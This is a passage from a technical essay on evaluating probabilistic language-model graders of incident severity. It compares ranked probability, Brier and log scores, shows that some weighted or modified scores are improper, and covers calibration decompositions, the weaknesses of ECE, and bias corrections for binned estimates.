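|---|---|---|---|
| A (true frequencies) | 0.405 | 0.610 | 1.53 |
| B (overconfident) | 0.514 | 0.804 | infinite |
| C (certain) | 0.600 | 1.000 | infinite |
| D (base rates) | 0.540 | 0.700 | 1.85 |

All three scores rank A first, and with these four graders any strictly proper score would, because A's groups are informative and A reports the true frequencies for each. B scores slightly better than base rates on RPS but clearly worse on the Brier score. B puts too much probability on one grade, but its errors are mostly one level off, which RPS penalizes lightly.

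The log score can't distinguish B from C. B gave "serious" a probability of zero in the low group, where six incidents were serious, and a single such case makes the average infinite. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, regards this sensitivity to single items as a major problem when some of the reference labels are wrong. Human grades of severity or quality usually include some wrong ones. Zeros are also common when the probabilities come from a handful of repeated runs, since a grade that never came up in ten runs gets a probability of zero. One can replace the zeros with a small number, but the log score then depends heavily on the number chosen.

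### The case against RPS in football

The longest argument about RPS concerns football, where the three results have an order: a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, a manuscript submitted in 2011, reviewed nine earlier studies and found that none had used a score that takes this order into account. They invented five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, and said which forecast should score better. Of the scores they tried, only RPS rated that forecast better in all five matches.

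The most contested of Constantinou and Fenton's example matches ends in a home win. Forecast α gives home win, draw and away win the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), and forecast β gives (0.55, 0.10, 0.35). β does better on the Brier and log scores because it gave the actual result more probability. α does better on RPS, where lower is better, scoring 0.126 to β's 0.163 after division by K − 1. Constantinou and Fenton defend the RPS ranking with the example of a gambler who bets that the home team will not lose. That bet has a 95 percent chance of winning under α and 65 percent under β.

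Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects this method because one result can't show which forecast was better, which depends on the true probabilities. If a home win had a true probability of 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 would be better than a forecast of 1, even though the forecast of 1 scores better whenever the home team wins. Wheatcroft also finds it odd that, even if a home win were certain, RPS would give a better score to the forecast with less probability on a home win, because this rewards probability on a draw that could not happen. A gambler who wants to bet on "home win or draw" should add the two probabilities and score the sum as a separate yes-or-no forecast.

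Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each score identifies the better forecaster. In the first simulation, one forecaster always gave the true probabilities of a match and the other always gave the alternative forecast from Constantinou and Fenton's pair. The second simulation used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 real matches, taking the odds for one match as the true probabilities and the odds for a similar match as the imperfect forecast. For the same number of matches, the log score generally identified the perfect forecaster more often than RPS did. The Brier score also did better than RPS when the two forecasts were very similar, but the two scores did not differ significantly when the forecasts were further apart.

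The result can be explained with one of the pairs, in which both forecasts give a home win a probability of 0.60 and differ only in how they divide the rest between a draw and an away win. A home win is therefore no evidence about which forecaster is right, and the log and Brier scores treat the two equally when it happens. RPS gives a better score to whichever forecaster gave the draw a higher probability. This evens out over many matches, but until then it adds noise.

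No one seems to have replied directly to Wheatcroft, but there are good answers to the argument when it is applied to grading. The simulations measure how fast a score detects a perfect forecaster, and no language model grader is perfect. Wheatcroft accepts that choosing the better of two imperfect forecasters is subjective, and leaves that question to future work. Comparing grader B with the base rates raises the same question. The answer depends on whether near misses matter less than distant ones, and on a severity scale they usually do. If α and β were forecasts for an incident whose true severity is the lowest of three grades, β would have given the highest grade a 35 percent chance, so a team that escalates severe incidents would have good reason to prefer α.

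Wheatcroft's advice to the gambler is also close to what RPS already does. RPS scores the yes-or-no forecast at every threshold, and a report can list those scores separately, as the table for the four graders does. A team that acts on only one threshold should look at that threshold's column and ignore the total.

Reference grades are also less certain than football results. Another panel might well have graded a "serious" incident "critical", but it is unlikely to have graded it "none". A score that penalizes small errors less than large ones therefore depends less on which panel did the grading.

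Sports forecasters have kept using RPS. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* describes it as the conventional score in the *Journal of Quantitative Analysis in Sports*, which published Constantinou and Fenton's paper in 2012. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) reports RPS and the log score side by side for match results. Reporting both is sensible for graders too, as long as they never give a grade a probability of zero. Wheatcroft counts it in the log score's favour that a difference in bits can be converted into a ratio of probabilities. A's advantage of 0.32 bits over D means that A typically gave the true grade about 25 percent more probability.

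### A replacement that rewards false certainty

Galdran recommends RPS but objects that it implicitly favors symmetric forecasts. Suppose the true grade is the middle one of three. The forecast (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) scores 0.09 after division by K − 1, and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) scores 0.1025. The second forecast scores worse although it gave the true grade more probability.

On a single item, a more symmetric forecast can score better than one that gave the correct grade a higher probability, but this gives the grader no reason to make its forecasts more symmetric. If the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), reporting (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) worsens the expected score by raising it 0.0425. The (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) forecast also has a real fault when the middle grade is correct, because it gave a 45 percent chance to the grade below the lower threshold.

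Galdran's remedy is the squared absolute RPS. It adds up the absolute gaps at the thresholds first and squares the total afterwards:

squared absolute RPS = (Σₖ |Fₖ − Oₖ|)² / (K − 1)²

The two forecasts now score 0.09 and 0.0625, so the second one wins. Lane gives another motive for the change: the penalty for a certain but wrong grade now grows with the square of the distance, as it does in QWK. (Lane's formula divides by K − 1 instead of its square, which makes no difference to any comparison on the same scale.)

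The remedy makes the score improper. For example, suppose a grader believes the probabilities are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), perhaps because an incident report leaves unclear whether anyone was in the building that collapsed.

| Report | Score if lowest | Score if middle | Score if highest | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.232 |
| Certain of the middle (0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.200 |

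The grader gets a better expected score by assigning 100% probability to the grade it considers least likely. With the ordinary RPS, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.24 and the false one 0.40.

The problem extends beyond this example. The sum of absolute gaps is the average distance, in levels, between the grader's distribution and the reference grade. Its square can't be smaller than the squared distance from the distribution's mean to the reference grade. So whenever the mean of a grader's beliefs falls exactly on a grade, no report has a better expected score than claiming certainty of that grade. Among the 100 incidents, the squared absolute RPS gives the overconfident grader B a better score (0.084) than the honest grader A (0.087).

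No one seems to have pointed out this flaw in print. Lane reviews 82 calibration metrics and calls the ordinary RPS proper, but repeats the formula for the squared absolute version without discussing whether that version is proper.

An experiment suggests that training on a different improper measure can make a model's probabilities worse. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* compared neural networks trained with the log score, which is proper, with networks trained to maximize a version of QWK that accepts probabilities. The paper shows that this version is improper. When the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), a forecast of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) scores better than the truth. In predicting the quality of 1,599 red wines on six levels, the network trained on QWK had a slightly higher QWK than an ordinary classifier trained with the log score, 0.575 against 0.532.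 But its RPS, divided by K − 1, was 0.094 against 0.062, and its log score was about six times as high. On a second task, sorting photographs of faces into seven age groups, its RPS was about twice as high, and even its QWK was lower when computed from the final grades. The networks had the same architecture apart from the last layer, so the difference came mainly from the training objective.

### Giving rare grades more weight

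In many collections, the grades that matter most are rare. Ten of the 100 incidents are critical, so they get only a tenth of the weight in the average RPS, though each can add more to it than a mild incident can. Thuy and colleagues, who have the same problem with exam questions, propose a balanced RPS that weights each item by one divided by the number of items with the same reference grade. This averages the RPS within each grade and then gives every grade equal weight.

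The weights change which forecast is best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), citing a result by Gneiting and Ranjan, explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best forecast is then proportional to the true probability times the weight. For the balanced RPS, the weight is one over the base rate, so

best report for grade k ∝ true probability of k / base rate of k

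In the low group, the true probabilities are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0) and the base rates are (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). Dividing the first by the second gives (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0), which becomes (0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0) after rescaling to sum to one. In the high group, the best report is about (0.05, 0.18, 0.32, 0.45), which gives "critical" a probability of 0.45 although only a quarter of these incidents are critical. If grader A reported these distorted probabilities, its balanced RPS would be 0.432, better than the 0.479 it gets by reporting honestly. Its ordinary RPS would be worse, at 0.444 instead of 0.405.

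The distorted probabilities would be correct for a collection in which the four grades are equally common and incidents of each grade look the way they do here. The balanced RPS is the right choice if the grader will work on such a collection, or if equal shares are a better guess at the mix of grades it will meet than the shares in the labelled sample. It also measures what Thuy and colleagues wanted to know, which is how well a model copes with each level regardless of how common that level is. But if people are going to read 0.45 as "about 45 in 100 of these incidents are critical", the ordinary RPS is the right score for choosing graders.

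A skill score for the balanced version also needs a different baseline. The best forecast for a grader that can't tell the incidents apart gives each grade a probability of 0.25, for a balanced RPS of 0.625. The base rates score worse, at 0.710, so using them as the reference would make every grader look more skilful than it is.

Scoring only the critical incidents has a stronger form of the same defect. *Forecaster's Dilemma* shows that evaluating forecasters only on cases with a particular outcome encourages them to exaggerate the chance of that outcome. A grader that always gives "critical" a probability of 1 gets a perfect RPS of 0 on the ten critical incidents.

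Weighting the thresholds avoids this, because the weights don't depend on the reference grade. Honest probabilities minimize the penalty at each threshold, so they still minimize the weighted sum. If the cut between "serious" and "critical" counts five times as much as the others, the skill scores of A, B and C are 0.22, 0.06 and −0.11, close to what they were before. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for weighted scores that remain proper, notes that such weights can change the ranking of two imperfect forecasters and may make it harder to detect a difference between them. The evaluator should therefore base the weights on how serious a mistake at each threshold is, and set them before seeing the results.

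## What do reliability, resolution and uncertainty each measure?

Graders B and D have similar scores on the 100 incidents, 0.514 and 0.540, for opposite reasons. B sorts the incidents usefully but states its probabilities badly. D states accurate probabilities, but they are the same for every incident. To see which fault a grader has, we can split the ranked probability score (RPS) into three terms:

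RPS = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Resolution has a minus sign because more of it improves the score. Reliability has a plus sign, so a high value is bad, which makes the name confusing. Some newer papers therefore use "miscalibration" for reliability and "discrimination" for resolution, including *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023).

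### Deriving the split for one threshold

At a single threshold, such as the one between "none" and "minor", all items that received the same forecast form one group. For each group, w is its share of all items, f is the probability the grader gave to a grade below the threshold, and o is the share of the group's items that were actually below it. The share of all items below the threshold is b.

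The algebra that showed why honest probabilities score best also works with the observed share o in place of the grader's belief. It gives each group an average penalty of

o(1 − o) + (f − o)²

The term (f − o)² is the penalty for stating f when the frequency was o. The term o(1 − o) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome within the group, and it would remain even if the grader stated the frequency exactly.

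The law of total variance says that the average variance within groups equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. Hebling Vieira (2026) uses it in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* to reach the final form:

average penalty = b(1 − b) − Σ w(o − b)² + Σ w(f − o)²

The three parts are uncertainty, resolution and reliability, in that order. For grader B at the cut between "none" and "minor", the forecasts are 0.90 for the low group and 0 for the high group, the observed shares are 0.60 and 0.10, and the overall share is 0.40. This gives

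- uncertainty: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240
- resolution: 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.060
- reliability: 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.058

and 0.240 − 0.060 + 0.058 = 0.238, which is B's penalty at this threshold.

Siegert's shortcut computes the three terms from the scores of three forecasts: the one the grader issued, a recalibrated one that replaces each forecast with the outcome frequencies observed when the grader issued it, and the base-rate forecast. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score. In the example, A is the recalibrated version of both B and C, and D is the base-rate forecast, so B's reliability is 0.514 − 0.405 = 0.109 and its resolution is 0.540 − 0.405 = 0.135.

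### Adding up the thresholds

The RPS is a sum of penalties over thresholds, so its reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms are also sums over thresholds. Merkle and Hartman (2018) use this property in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* to handle questions with ordered answers.

| Threshold | Uncertainty | Resolution of A, B and C | Reliability of B | Reliability of C |
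|---|---|---|---|---|
| none / minor | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| minor / serious | 0.210 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.070 |
| serious / critical | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Sum | 0.540 | 0.135 | 0.109 | 0.195 |

A and D have a reliability of 0, and D also has a resolution of 0. B and C provide exactly as much information about the incidents as A, but their probabilities are miscalibrated. D's probabilities are calibrated but provide no information beyond the base rates. B can be corrected by assigning different probabilities to the same two groups, while D would have to distinguish between the incidents better.

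The skill score from the previous section equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so a grader beats the base rates exactly when its resolution is larger than its reliability. B does so narrowly, with a resolution of 0.135 and a reliability of 0.109, and C does not.

Uncertainty depends only on the reference grades. For three ordered categories, *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011) gives it as half the sum of q(1 − q) for the lowest and highest categories, where q is a category's base rate. The half comes from dividing the RPS by K − 1, where K is the number of categories. Without that division, uncertainty on a four-grade scale is 0.625 if all grades are equally common. It reaches its maximum of 0.75 when half the items have the lowest grade and half the highest, because a forecaster without information then risks the largest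 errors.

Resolution can't exceed uncertainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the terms to people's estimates of the probability that a cell was a "blast" cell. Half the cells were blast cells, so uncertainty was 0.25. Resolution could range from 0, for someone who always answered 50 percent, to 0.25, for someone who never gave the two kinds of cell the same probability.

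Resolution depends on the items as well as the grader. In the collection where the low group makes up 90 percent of the incidents, the resolution of A, B and C falls from 0.135 to 0.051 because there are fewer severe incidents to pick out. B's probabilities are about as miscalibrated as before, with reliability going from 0.109 to 0.102, so B scores worse than the base rates there because its resolution fell.

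Merkle and Hartman compared four systems that forecast 76 geopolitical questions, about a fifth of which had ordered answers. System 1 had the best resolution (0.607) but the worst reliability (0.198) and the worst overall score. System 2 had slightly lower resolution (0.597) but better reliability (0.149), and it had the best overall score.

The split depends on how we group the incidents. For the figures above, we put incidents in the same group only if they received the same whole distribution. Arnold and colleagues describe the alternative of grouping incidents separately at each threshold, by their probability of being below it. This changes nothing for A, B and D. But C gives every incident a probability of 1 of being below "critical", so with this grouping it has no resolution at that threshold. Its total resolution becomes 0.120 and its total reliability 0.180, while its RPS is still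 0.600.

Grouping by whole distribution credits C for the information its two grades carry about critical incidents, since none of the incidents it grades "none" is critical. Grouping by threshold uses only C's probability of "critical". Arnold and colleagues regard treating thresholds separately as a drawback, but they also reject exact grouping by whole distribution for practical use, because it fails when no two forecasts are identical. This is usually the case with real graders. Estimating the terms from a limited number of labels is a separate problem.

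### Where grader B is overconfident

B's reliability of 0.109 is an average over two groups and three thresholds. The next table shows the probability B gave to a grade below each threshold, followed by the observed share of grades below it.

| Threshold | Low group: stated, observed | High group: stated, observed |
|---|---|---|
| none / minor | 0.90, 0.60 | 0, 0.10 |
| minor / serious | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.40 |
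| serious / critical | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.75 |

About half of the total, 0.054, comes from the top left cell, where B gives mild-looking incidents far too high a probability of no harm. Another third, 0.036, comes from the high group at the middle threshold, where B gives a 90 percent chance of at least "serious" but only 60 percent of the incidents are that bad. The other four cells together add 0.019.

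Reliability squares the gaps, so it doesn't show their direction, but the table does. B understates the severity of the low group. In the high group, it overstates the chance of at least "serious" but understates the chance of "critical". Raising or lowering all of B's grades would therefore not fix these errors.

The gap at the highest threshold adds only 0.009, but it may be the most important gap for a team that escalates critical incidents.

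### A forecast can't gain resolution from processing

Bröcker's proof that every strictly proper score can be split in this way uses s(p, q), the expected score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q. An honest forecast has the expected score e(q) = s(q, q), which Bröcker calls the entropy of q. The extra cost of forecasting p instead is the divergence d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q). Strict propriety means that this cost is positive unless p equals q. If f is the forecast, o the distribution of grades observed after that forecast and b the base rates, then

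expected score = e(b) − average of d(b, o) + average of d(f, o)

For the RPS, d is the sum of the squared gaps between cumulative probabilities, which gives the formulas above. For the log score, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. On that score, the 100 incidents have an uncertainty of 1.85 bits, and A, B and C each have a resolution of 0.32 bits. B and C have infinite log scores only because their reliability terms are infinite, so their total scores don't reflect the information their probabilities still carry.

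Bröcker also formalized what it means for one forecast to be better informed than another. Forecast 1 is *sufficient* for forecast 2 if someone who had only forecast 1 could imitate forecast 2, adding random choices where necessary, so well that the imitation had the same statistical relationship with the outcomes. This always holds when forecast 2 can be computed from forecast 1. Bröcker shows that forecast 2 then has at most the resolution of forecast 1:

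resolution of 2 = resolution of 1 − average of d(o₂, o₁)

Here o₁ and o₂ are the distributions of outcomes observed after each forecast. Rounding probabilities, keeping only the most probable grade or turning a distribution into "pass" or "fail" can therefore lose resolution but never add any. It also follows that A, B and C have the same resolution. Each of B's two distributions corresponds to exactly one of A's and one of C's, so we can compute any of these graders' forecasts from any other's. We can compute D's forecast while ignoring A's, but we can't recover A's forecasts from D's.

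A more informative forecast can get a worse score. Bröcker warns that a score may rank two unreliable forecasts in either order, even if one is sufficient for the other. For example, C is sufficient for D but has the worse RPS, because its reliability term (0.195) is larger than its resolution term (0.135). If neither forecast is sufficient for the other, the ranking may depend on which score we choose.

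Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, add a loss that the three terms leave out, which arises when a forecaster reduces the information available about a case to a less informative forecast. In their example, two types of case are equally common, and an event happens in 90 percent of cases of the first type and 10 percent of the second. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than that of forecasting 0.9 for the first type and 0.1 for the second.

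Grader D is the extreme case, but A may have the same problem. A's reliability is 0, so its entire RPS of 0.405 is uncertainty that its two groups leave unresolved. The forecasts and grades don't show how much of that uncertainty a closer reading of the incidents could remove. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that calibration checks can't detect this loss, and that estimating it takes information about the cases themselves.

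### What expected calibration error misses

Most machine learning papers measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. ECE looks only at the probability of the most probable grade. We sort the items into bins by that probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of items for which the most probable grade was right:

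ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |share correct − average probability|

In the low group, B gives its most probable grade a probability of 0.90, but that grade is right for 60 percent of the incidents. In the high group, the probability is 0.80 and the grade is right for 35 percent. B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.36. C is always certain and right half the time, so its ECE is 0.50. A and D both have an ECE of 0.

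ECE therefore can't distinguish the informative grader A from the uninformative grader D, which is the first of seven weaknesses Lane lists. The reliability term can't either, since it is also 0 for both. But the split also has a resolution term, and its three terms combine into a proper score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends such splits over ECE for this reason. The calibration part of the Brier score is "binning-free", as the paper calls it, only if many items share exactly the same forecast.

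A grader can lower its ECE by discarding information. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, while one who reports the true probabilities has an expected ECE of at least 1/3. *JUCAL* (2026) describes another method, which it calls "absurd", in which a model replaces the probability of its top choice with its overall accuracy and spreads the rest randomly over the other options in smaller amounts. If C did this, it would give 0.50 to every grade it chose, and its ECE would drop from 0.50 to 0 without any gain in information.

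ECE also ignores every grade except the most probable one, which is at least as serious a flaw on an ordered scale. Suppose A changed its distribution for the low group from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0) to (0.60, 0, 0.10, 0.30). It would then give a 30 percent chance of "critical" to 60 incidents, none of which is critical. Its ECE would still be 0, but its reliability would be 0.108, almost as bad as B's. If the 0.30 moved from "minor" to "serious" instead, ECE would again be 0 and reliability would be 0.054, because the RPS penalty is half as large when the same probability moves half as far.

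Lane distinguishes three levels of calibration. Confidence calibration concerns only the probability of the most likely grade, class-wise calibration concerns the probability of each grade separately, and multiclass calibration concerns the whole distribution. ECE tests only confidence calibration, the weakest of the three. When items are grouped by whole distribution, the reliability term is zero only if multiclass calibration, the strongest, holds. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that most commonly used calibration errors can be zero for a model that is far from calibrated, and that ECE is still the most popular.

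A tiny change in the forecasts can also make ECE jump. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this with a forecaster who moves from 0.5 to just above or just below it. Similarly, if grader D raised its probability of "none" from 0.400 to 0.401 for the low group and cut it to 0.399 for the high group, the two groups would fall into different bins and ECE would rise from 0 to 0.24.

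Reliability would also rise, from 0 to about 0.135, but resolution would rise by almost the same amount, so the RPS would barely change. The altered D would sort the incidents as well as A, but its probabilities would barely reflect this. Its reliability should therefore be read alongside its resolution and total score.

ECE remains useful for judges that report only a verdict and a confidence in it, because there is no distribution to check.

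### Sharp forecasts without information

A sharp forecast puts most of its probability on one grade or a few neighbouring ones. Arnold and colleagues treat sharpness as a property of the forecast alone, so we can measure it without reference grades. One measure is the expected RPS if the grader's own probabilities are right, which is the sum of F(1 − F) over the thresholds, where F is the cumulative probability. Lower values mean sharper forecasts.

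| Grader | RPS its own probabilities imply | Actual RPS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.126 | 0.514 |
| C | 0 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.540 | 0.540 |

C is the sharpest of the four but has the worst score. If a grader is calibrated, its implied RPS equals uncertainty minus resolution, so sharper forecasts mean more resolution. This may be why Bröcker and Lane give "sharpness" as another name for resolution. According to Hebling Vieira, Frederick Sanders used the word in 1963 for uncertainty minus resolution. The names are interchangeable only when the forecasts are calibrated.

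Suppose instead that a grader E assigns grades at random but in the right numbers: "none" to 40 incidents, "minor" to 30, "serious" to 20 and "critical" to 10, each with a probability of 1. Suppose also that the incidents given each grade have the same mix of reference grades as the whole collection. E is as sharp as a grader can be, but its resolution is 0 because that mix is the same whichever grade E gives. Its reliability is 0.540 and its RPS is 1.080, twice that of the base-rate forecast. A language model judge that always gives its chosen grade a probability near 1 could otherwise be like A or like E, and we can't tell which from its confidence alone.

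### Five meanings of "calibration"

Studies of language model judges use "calibration" to mean at least five different things. The table applies one measure of each to the example graders, and which grader is best depends on the measure.

| Meaning of "calibrated" | Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities match frequencies | Reliability | 0 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.540 |
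| Grades are close to human grades | MAE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Ranking is right | Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | undefined | 0 |
| Scores are near 1 for positives and near 0 for negatives | Gap in average probability of harm | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall spread matches human grades | Earth mover's distance | 0 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

To forecasters, calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which the reliability term measures. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the word this way in testing 14 models on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. It reports ECE and two of its variants, along with the Brier and log scores. The Brier and log scores are not pure measures of calibration, because they also improve when a judge has more resolution.

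Subasic and colleagues define calibration as a map from a judge's raw scores to scores closer to the human ones, and their main measure is the mean absolute error (MAE). MAE equals the RPS of forecasts that put all their probability on one grade, so it mixes reliability, resolution and uncertainty. A lower MAE may mean better information, better-placed grades or less varied items.

Of the three, rank correlation is closest to measuring resolution, and it does not measure reliability. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs, each pair showing the code before and after a language model cleaned it up. The judge ranked the versions much as the human did (correlation 0.77) but reported an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. The paper concludes that judges should be "calibrated on effect size, not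 only on ranking".

*LLM Judges as Raters* gives a human baseline for the differences in strictness that rank correlation misses. On its English essays, two trained human raters differed in average strictness by at most 1 percent of the score range, while the models differed by 15 to 33 percent.

Resolution still differs from ranking. If A swapped its two distributions, so that mild incidents got the severe forecast and severe incidents got the mild one, its rank correlation would turn negative, but its resolution would remain 0.135. Anyone who knew about the swap could still use the information in the forecasts. The swap would worsen the score only through reliability, which would rise to about 0.56.

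Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, had models judge whether products match search queries. They write that an ideally calibrated system gives relevant pairs scores close to 1 and irrelevant pairs scores close to 0. Only a perfect grader can meet this standard and also give probabilities that match the observed frequencies. For any other grader, the standard mixes resolution with sharpness and can reward overconfidence.

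When asked whether an incident caused any harm, A gives harmful incidents an average probability of 0.70 and harmless ones 0.45. C gives 0.60 and 0.10, a gap twice as wide, although its probabilities are much worse. Divekar and Majumder also adjust the scores on labelled data with isotonic regression, which does address reliability because it fits a rising curve to the observed frequencies.

**Matching the overall spread.** An appendix on "judge calibration" in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports the average and standard deviation of each judge's scores on a scale from 1 to 5. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher scores than the other four on every dimension. Subasic and colleagues compare the judge's whole distribution of scores with the human one using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move,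 and how many levels, to turn the first into the second.

A matching spread is necessary for perfect reliability but far from sufficient. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the condition "global balance" and note that it puts no constraint on how forecasts and outcomes go together. Grader E meets it perfectly with random grades. Hebling Vieira's version of the Brier score makes the gap visible for a single threshold:

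Brier score = (σ_F − σ_Y)² + 2σ_Fσ_Y(1 − ρ) + (μ_F − μ_Y)²

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the forecasts (F) and outcomes (Y), and ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Matching the spread removes the terms with σ_F − σ_Y and μ_F − μ_Y. All of E's penalty is in the middle term, because E's ρ is 0.

Forcing a grader's forecasts to vary as much as the outcomes can worsen its score. For a given correlation ρ, the score is best when σ_F equals ρ times σ_Y, so forecasts that correlate imperfectly with the outcomes should vary less than the outcomes do. At the cut between "none" and "minor", A's probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes and vary exactly half as much. The right comparison is between the average of a grader's distributions and the panel's share of each grade. A's average matches those shares exactly, even though its most probable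 grade is always "none" or "serious".

"Reliability" has similar problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses it for a group of properties, including accuracy, kappa and resistance to bias. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a judge is reliable on an item if its score falls within a set tolerance of an expert's. Neither meaning matches the reliability term, and in both papers higher reliability is better, whereas a good reliability term is low.

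## How can these quantities be estimated from limited labels?

We split a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty by grouping items that received the same forecast. Graders A to D use at most two distributions each, so their groups are large. A grader that takes its probabilities from a model's internal scores may give 300 incidents 300 different distributions, which leaves one incident in each group. The observed share in such a group can only be 0 or 1, so recalibration would seem to make every forecast perfect. The whole ranked probability score (RPS) would then count as reliability, and the grader would get the highest possible resolution, however uninformative its forecasts are. We have to pool incidents with similar forecasts to get useful estimates.

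### Binning

The usual method is to sort the incidents into bins, as for the expected calibration error, but to do this separately for each threshold, using the grader's probability that the grade is below that threshold. In the formulas, the average forecast in a bin then replaces the shared forecast f, and the share of the bin's incidents below the threshold replaces o.

Stephenson and colleagues showed that the three terms no longer add up to the score after binning, because the forecasts inside a bin still differ. The full identity has two more terms:

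average penalty = uncertainty − resolution + reliability + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The variance term measures how much forecasts vary around their bin's average. The covariance term, which includes a factor of 2, is positive if incidents below the threshold tend to get the higher forecasts in their bin.

We can check this with grader A at the cut between "none" and "minor" by putting all 100 incidents in one bin. Reliability is 0 because the average forecast and the observed share are both 0.40, and resolution is 0 because there is only one bin. The three usual terms therefore add up to 0.240. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.060 and subtracting the covariance term of 0.120 gives A's actual penalty of 0.180.

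Stephenson and colleagues add both terms to resolution, because one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove them. This "generalized resolution" is 0.060 for A, the same as its resolution without binning. The difference between generalized and ordinary resolution also shows how much the score would worsen if users received only the bin averages. In their example, 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal had a Brier score of 0.19, but with few bins the sum of the three usual terms was up to 25 percent higher. BSC's R code, *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score*, returns the two extra terms.

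The extra terms correct the sum, but the reliability estimate still depends on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability, for forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. The diagram's shape differed drastically with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

### Perfect graders that look unreliable

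Suppose we draw another 100 incidents from the same source and A grades them. A's probabilities are still exactly right, but the shares in the new sample will differ from them by chance. In a group of m incidents, the observed share below a threshold varies around F, the true probability, with variance F(1 − F)/m. The group's weight in the reliability term is m/n, where n is the number of all incidents, so the group size cancels:

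expected reliability estimate = (1/n) × sum of F(1 − F) over all groups and thresholds

For A, F(1 − F) adds up to 0.33 in the low group and 0.5175 in the high group, so the expected estimate is 0.8475/100, or about 0.0085, although the true value is 0. The error is small because there are only two groups. If meaningless differences in A's probabilities split the incidents into 20 bins, 12 from the low group and 8 from the high group, the expected estimate would be 0.081. That is about three quarters of the reliability of B (0.109), which is actually overconfident.

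The 20 bins also inflate A's resolution, from 0.135 to about 0.21. The two errors nearly cancel in the RPS, so an evaluator can't detect them from the total. An evaluator who trusted these estimates would expect recalibration to lower A's RPS from 0.405 to 0.324, although no recalibration can improve it. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score*, warns that the standard estimates are too optimistic in this way.

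Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard method overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. Resolution comes out too low when there are few groups and their outcomes are nearly certain. Their correction subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin. For one threshold, with m items in a bin and w as the bin's share of all items, it is

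corrected reliability = Σ w [(f − o)² − o(1 − o)/(m − 1)]

The correction also subtracts the same noise term from resolution and adds b(1 − b)/(n − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, where b is the overall share below the threshold. The total score stays the same. For B, reliability falls from 0.109 to 0.100, resolution falls from 0.135 to 0.132 and uncertainty rises from 0.540 to 0.545.

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition is free of bias. Their formula can produce negative values, and it doesn't work for a bin with one item, because the noise can't be estimated from a single item. A's corrected reliability on the original 100 incidents is −0.009, because the invented shares match its probabilities more closely than would normally happen by chance. A small negative value means there is no sign of miscalibration. The correction also doesn't remove random error from the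 estimates. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives formulas for the size of that error, with and without the correction.

### Letting the data choose the bins

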